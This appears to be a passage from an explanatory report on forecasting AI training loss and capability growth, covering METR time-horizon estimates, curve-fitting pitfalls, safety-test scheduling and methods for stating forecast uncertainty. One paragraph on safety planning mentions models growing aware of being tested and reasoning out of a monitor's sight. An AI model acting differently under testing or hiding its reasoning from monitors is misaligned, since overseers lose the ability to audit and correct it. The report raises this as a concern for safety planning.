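The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, a horizon would take about 11 months to grow from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

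When a model has few failures, its horizon estimate also depends more on the assumptions behind the fitted curve. METR's March 2026 modelling correction changed the estimates for recent models most, lowering some by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about a month of progress at the fast rate, but it also flattens the trend. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the horizon doubled every 113 days by the January figures. Lowering only the later value by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to 130 days.

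Forecasters can just as easily find a slowdown that isn't there. In early 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-shaped curve fitted METR's data and that its steepest point had already passed. The next leading model's result was above that curve.

Three of METR's January estimates show how this can happen: 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. An S-shaped curve that starts near zero can pass exactly through all three, with a ceiling of 400 minutes, or less than seven hours. It predicts about six hours for the release date of Claude Opus 4.6, half of METR's estimate for that model. An exponential curve through the first and last of the three estimates predicts a little over eight hours, which is also too low but closer.

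METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that model alone didn't rule out the lower curve. In May, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, more than twice the ceiling, though it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. The ceiling is uncertain for the same reason as a loss floor. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

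Adding unreleased models can also change an estimated trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz's commentary on METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up in capability growth from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. He thinks the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Outsiders normally see only the public models. Kaplan's published loss curve ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the last of these scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

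### What a loss forecast can support in safety planning

A good loss forecast lets a developer plan when to test and when to have stronger security in place. Suppose the compute used in a developer's largest run grows fourfold each year. The 4% error that Choshen and colleagues considered typical at best then corresponds to a factor of five to eight in compute, or 14 to 18 months of growth. An error of 0.2%, like Delphi's, corresponds to about three weeks. A developer with a well-controlled recipe can therefore predict fairly precisely when its next run will reach a given loss, which an outsider extending a line through release dates cannot do.

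The forecast also helps the developer spot faults and schedule safety tests during the run. If the loss is well below the forecast curve, the held-out text may have leaked into the training data, or the model may be better than planned. If the model is better, the developer should run the safety tests earlier, because the model will reach the loss they were scheduled for sooner than expected.

A loss forecast cannot show that the first model at a new scale will lack a particular ability, because the developer has no tested model with the same loss. If the developer predicts a loss of 0.70 and the run finishes at exactly 0.70, the developer has learned that the recipe works at that scale, but still has to test whether the model can, for example, break into a computer network.

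Developers should test a model before using it internally, not just before releasing it. If staff use a new model to write code or design its successor, a dangerous ability can cause harm before the model is released. Kaplan suggests that developers wait before using a frontier model internally to build the next one. Developers also need to repeat the tests after reinforcement learning, since a model like o3 can be far more capable than its base model at the same pretraining loss.

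Even careful tests may give less reassurance at a new scale than they did at the old one. Pachocki expects auditing for misalignment to work less well as losses fall, and expects models to become more aware of being tested. Kaplan concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out for a monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 was already better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to. A developer may therefore need new tests for a new scale. These take time to build, so an accurate loss forecast would also help the developer plan them in advance.

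Overestimating a model's ability has very different consequences from underestimating it. A developer that overestimates it spends money on safeguards it didn't need and may delay a useful product. Repeated false alarms also make the next warning easier to ignore. If the developer underestimates it, a model with a dangerous ability may already be in use behind safeguards designed for a weaker one, and some of the harm may be irreversible. Lower loss indicates a more capable model, so a loss forecast is dangerous when it is too high.

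A planner can allow for this by preparing for more than the central forecast. If each point of under-prediction is k times as bad as a point of over-prediction, the planner minimizes the expected loss by preparing for the score that the model has a k/(k + 1) chance of staying below. This again uses the pinball loss, but for the uncertainty of one forecast instead of the spread of scores among models. Epoch's average error of 6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 if the errors are normally distributed. With that standard deviation and k = 19, a planner whose central forecast is 60% should prepare for a model that scores 72%.

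People will disagree about k, partly because the developer loses the most from a delay, while an accident may mostly harm other people. The calculation is also too optimistic for many of the abilities that matter most. Epoch's 6-point error was an average for overall scores over one tenfold step, and some of its errors on single tasks were very large. A dangerous ability is usually more like a single task than an overall score. If nobody has thought of the ability, there is also no forecast to add a margin to.

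## How to design and report a forecast of a larger run

A developer can choose the recipe, runs and tests for a forecast, but can't remove its uncertainty. Li and colleagues offer a checklist of details to report rather than prescribe a single method, because no known set of steps guarantees a good fit. Still, the forecasts that worked and those that failed suggest a sensible order of work.

### The procedure

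Choshen and colleagues advise developers to start by setting an accuracy goal and a budget. The example curve has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15. If a developer can tolerate an error equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in compute at a loss of 2.0, the forecast must be within about 1% of the loss. After that, the work has seven steps.

1. Fix the recipe. Write down the data mixture, the ratio of tokens to parameters and the rule for every setting that changes with size. The rules must cover the target run too, and if the target will repeat text, some small runs should as well.
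2. Choose the scales. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated scales to be far more informative than many close together. With five or six, there are enough to fit a curve and still hold out the top one.
3. Tune the hyperparameters at each scale separately.
4. Fit the candidate formulas to the lower scales only.
5. Predict the highest scale and compare the prediction with the result.
6. Refit the chosen formula to all the runs.
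7. Publish the forecast before the target run ends, and preferably before it starts, as Liang reports Marin did.

The particle-physics study *Predict before you train* followed much of this order. The researchers fitted their law to 136 combinations of model size and compute across ten compute budgets, and only then trained the five larger models. The average error was 0.26%.

In step 3, each loss used in the fit should be close to the best achievable at that scale. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) defines its data points this way. A developer can check the tuning from the spread of losses across random configurations. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. In Lourie and colleagues' model, the share of random configurations within x of the best achievable loss therefore grows as x^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of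 hyperparameters. If the best results don't follow this pattern, the search has probably missed the optimum.

Choosing the lowest loss also favours lucky runs. The particle-physics researchers kept the best result over several learning rates and random seeds. The lowest loss among five equally good runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below their mean, so a target model trained only once will tend to have a slightly higher loss than a curve fitted to such results predicts. A developer can avoid this by running the chosen settings again with a new seed and using the new loss in the fit.

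### How many runs at each scale

Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a tuning budget among scales. It combines the leverage of each scale, h_j, with the expected shortfall from imperfect tuning, which they write as A_j·M_j^(−2/γ_j) for M_j random configurations. The rule minimizes the total

Σ |h_j|·A_j·M_j^(−2/γ_j)

for a fixed budget Σ M_j·c_j, where c_j is the compute of one run at scale j. At the best division, a little more compute reduces the total equally at every scale, which gives

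M_j = (2·|h_j|·A_j / (γ_j·λ·c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2))

The constant λ is the same for all scales, and the developer sets it so that the runs use up the budget.

The derivation assumes that a run at each scale uses a fixed multiple of the compute of a run at the scale below, that tuning errors affect the forecast as they would in a straight-line fit, and that γ is 2 at the small scales and 1 at the large ones. In their example, there are four scales, each run uses four times the compute of a run at the scale below, and the target is one step beyond the largest scale. The top scale then gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the one below it but about 3.2 times the total compute. The table applies the rule to a budget that allows eight runs at the top scale, assuming that losses near the optimum cover the same range at each scale.

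| Relative cost of a run | Weight in the forecast | γ | Runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 64 | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | under 1% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 22% |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 69% |

If every scale got the same number of runs, the same compute would allow about nine at each, and the total would be about twice as large.

Lourie and colleagues leave running this protocol to future work, so nobody yet knows how well it works in practice. The division depends on the assumed γ, which they suggest checking afterwards against how quickly the error fell as each scale received more compute.

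Doing only one run at the second scale is also risky. That scale has no weight in a straight-line forecast, but when the floor is unknown, a small error in a middle run can change the estimated floor a lot. A developer who has to estimate the floor should therefore do more runs at the middle scales than the rule suggests. The rule also leaves out random variation between identical runs, which more tuning can't remove.

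An alternative is to choose runs as the results come in. *Spend Less, Fit Better* uses the results so far to pick each new run by its expected benefit to the forecast relative to its cost.

### Testing on the highest scale

Testing a scaling law on the largest runs is worthwhile because its error on the runs used to fit it usually understates its error on larger ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error rose from about 5% on the fitted models to about 8% on the larger ones. On the example curve, an 8% error at a loss of 3.5 corresponds to a factor of about three in compute, although the paper calls the result a clean transfer.

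The test needs no extra training, since the developer wants the largest runs for the final fit anyway. However, the tested law is weaker than the one the developer will use, because it is fitted without those runs. With four runs, each using ten times the compute of the last, leaving out the largest excludes 90% of the total compute. Refitting with all the runs should improve the law, but the refitted law is itself untested.

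The test can be too harsh or too lenient, depending on the source of the error. In the earlier four-run example, random error alone makes it slightly too harsh, because the typical miss is 1.83σ in the test and 1.58σ at the target. If the true curve bends steadily, the test is too lenient, because the miss at the target is 1.5 times the miss in the test.

A developer that changes the formula after a bad result on a held-out scale should test the new formula on another held-out scale, or report that it has had no independent test.

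A developer should test a scaling law by extrapolating as far as the forecast will. If the target will use 100 times the compute of the largest small run, the developer should also fit the law to runs with at most a hundredth of the compute of that largest run and check how well it predicts the result of that largest run. This test requires a wide range of scales, which is a good reason to include very small models if the developer can tune them properly.

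### Repeating the test at successive cutoffs

One held-out scale gives one error at one distance. By moving the cutoff, a developer can get several errors from the same runs. Suppose there are six, each with ten times the compute of the last. The true curve has the same steady upward bend as in the earlier example, there is no noise, and the developer fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute. All the forecasts are then too low, by these amounts:

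| Runs in the fit | Error at 10 times the compute | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smallest | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 smallest | 1.0% | 2.2% | |
| 5 smallest | 1.4% | | |

The errors grow with distance along each row. They also grow down each column, because a straight line fits a bent curve less well over a longer range. Random errors would vary in sign, so a table of errors that all share one sign is evidence that the formula is wrong. If a developer has to use the formula anyway, the next tenfold forecast will probably miss by more than 1.4%. In this example, it would miss by 1.9%.

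*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the benchmark pass rate of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model from fits with successively higher cutoffs on model size. The error generally fell as the fits included larger models, then levelled off. The study concludes that forecasts for these models on this benchmark were useful when extrapolating by up to a factor of about 100 in compute. Beyond that, the error increased and the fitted constants were unreliable. As in the Delphi midtraining comparison, the fits that extrapolated furthest also had the fewest runs.

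### Ways to state the uncertainty

The usual error bar comes from a bootstrap, which refits the forecast to resampled sets of runs and gives the range that contains most of the results. Each resample repeats some runs and omits others. With 20 runs, about 36% of the resamples omit the largest one. The interval therefore partly reflects how much the forecast depends on that run, which is useful, but it also mixes forecasts that extrapolate over different distances.

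*M3* (2026), a study of a model for financial-market data, used a version that keeps every run, adds randomly drawn fitting errors to the fitted losses, and refits the law. Its 20 runs covered five model sizes and four amounts of data. The 95% intervals were 0.26 to 0.51 for the model-size exponent and 4.97 to 5.56 for the loss floor. Yet a law fitted to models with up to 366 million parameters predicted the 1.27-billion-parameter runs with an average error of 0.53%. Because changes in the constants can offset one another, a developer should calculate a forecast from each refit instead of combining the extremes of each constant's interval.

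These intervals depend on the formula being right, as the M3 researchers point out. The intervals also leave out variation between repeated runs, because the study trained each configuration only once. Bryant and Liu add that a bootstrap interval describes uncertainty in the fitted curve, not the spread of new results around it. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the interval, but if the wrong formula makes the forecast 2% too low, the forecast will still be about 2% too low.

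The meaning of an interval also depends on what the researchers resampled. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) kept its fitted laws fixed and resampled the held-out results, so its intervals show how much the average test error depends on which configurations were tested. The study states that they exclude uncertainty from seeds and from fitting.

Fitting several formulas to the same runs gives some idea of how uncertain the curve's shape is. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted two formulas to the 221 Chinchilla runs with at most 4 billion parameters and tested them on larger models. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a quadratic in the logarithms. But a quadratic eventually either turns upward or falls below any floor, so it would be a poor choice for a much longer extrapolation. A developer can report the range of forecasts from all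 formulas that pass the held-out test and behave sensibly at the target. This range omits shapes nobody tried, and all the formulas may be wrong in the same way if the curve has a break beyond the data.

A Bayesian method can combine many curve shapes in one forecast. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* starts from a prior, a set of assumptions about which curves are likely, and returns a probability for each range of results. When the runs provide little information about the curve's shape, the forecast depends mainly on the prior.

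Repeating runs with new random seeds measures the variation due to chance, but it won't reveal a setting that is wrong in every run. It also helps the developer judge the formula. If repeats at each scale differ by only 0.1% but the runs lie 0.5% from the curve, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the variation. With three, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Choshen and colleagues prefer to use the compute for models of different sizes, which also provide information about the curve. A reasonable compromise is to repeat runs many times at a small scale and at least once at the largest scale the compute budget allows, since the variation may change with size.

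### Conformal bands and their limits

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, bases the error bar on past prediction errors. Bryant and Liu use it for forecasts at higher compute. They sort the runs by compute, fit the law to the lowest 40% and record the error, ln(predicted loss) − ln(observed loss), for every run above the cutoff. They then raise the cutoff by five percentage points and repeat, stopping after 85%. The band runs from

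L̂·e^(−q₊) to L̂·e^(−q₋)

where L̂ is the forecast loss and q₊ and q₋ are values near the top and bottom of the sorted errors. With 39 errors, a 90% band uses the second largest and the second smallest. If these are +0.015 and −0.005, a forecast of 2.00 has a band from 1.97 to 2.01. The band is lopsided because past forecasts were more often too high by a large amount than too low.

The method captures errors from a wrong formula as well as from chance, if those errors also appeared in the earlier predictions. For all four formulas that Bryant and Liu compared, the high-compute bands were wider on the children's stories, which were hard to fit, than on the Chinchilla runs. They also tried the method on the seven large Farseer runs, which used 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the rest. Their own formula and Farseer's gave narrow bands and forecasts close to the actual losses. The Chinchilla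 formula predicted too high a loss, but its wider band would have given a developer reason to trust the forecast less.

The usual guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the past errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 40, so it falls outside the band in the example at most 10% of the time. A target run with more compute than any past run breaks this condition if errors grow with scale. In the bent-curve example, the next tenfold error of 1.9% is larger than all three earlier errors, so a band based on those three would miss it.

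*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the guarantee to targets that differ from the past cases by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the target. The weights are likelihood ratios, which compare how often an input, here the compute, occurs among targets and among past cases. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) sets out the formula, which also gives the target a weight and assigns that weight to an infinite error. If each of the 39 errors has a weight of 1 and the target has a weight of 3, the target's share of the total weight is 7%. That exceeds the 5% allowed in each tail, so no finite 90% band exists.

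The problem is worse for a run larger than all the past ones, because no finite weights on the past runs can correct for the difference. *KMM-CP* (2026) requires any input possible for the target to be possible among the past cases too, and a compute budget ten times the largest past one does not meet that condition. Without a further assumption about the curve, the only band with guaranteed coverage is one that includes every possible loss.

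Bryant and Liu deal with this by calibrating on errors from earlier extrapolations. This is sensible, but it replaces the guarantee with an assumption that the next extrapolation is about as hard as the earlier ones. Their procedure also pools errors from short and long extrapolations, so the band may be too narrow for a distant target. A developer with enough runs can avoid this by calibrating only on errors from extrapolation factors similar to the target's.

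The number of errors can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 400 runs, the ten cutoffs produce about 1,500 errors, but these come from only 240 different runs. A 90% band needs at least 19 errors, and a developer with six runs can't get that many even by counting the errors from every cutoff.

### What to report

The forecast should give the expected loss with a range, explain which sources of error the range includes, and specify the formula and the held-out text. It should state the extrapolation factor next to the loss, along with the largest factor at which the developer has tested the law. A law tested only up to 10 times the compute used to fit it has little direct support at 300 times.

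Readers also need to know the compute and loss of the highest-compute run in the fit, how many times the developer repeated it, and how the forecast changes without it. Suppose the forecast is a loss of 1.97 with that run and 1.93 without it. On the example curve, this 2% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of about three in compute, so the developer should consider repeating the run before relying on the forecast.

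The report should give the fitted floor with its interval, and the forecast at each end of that interval, because the interval alone doesn't show how much the forecast at the target depends on the floor.

The developer should list each planned departure from the recipe, such as a longer context or a new data mixture, and state whether it expects the change to raise or lower the forecast quantity. If the developer changes something during the run, it can publish a revised forecast but should keep the original beside it. After the run, it should list any restarts and repairs.

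A developer should publish the equivalent-compute errors of all its past forecasts, with their signs, their extrapolation factors and the constants used to convert the errors to compute. Ten past forecasts are too few for a 90% conformal band, but they give a rough guide. If the next forecast is no harder than those ten, the chance that its error will be larger than all of theirs is about one in eleven.
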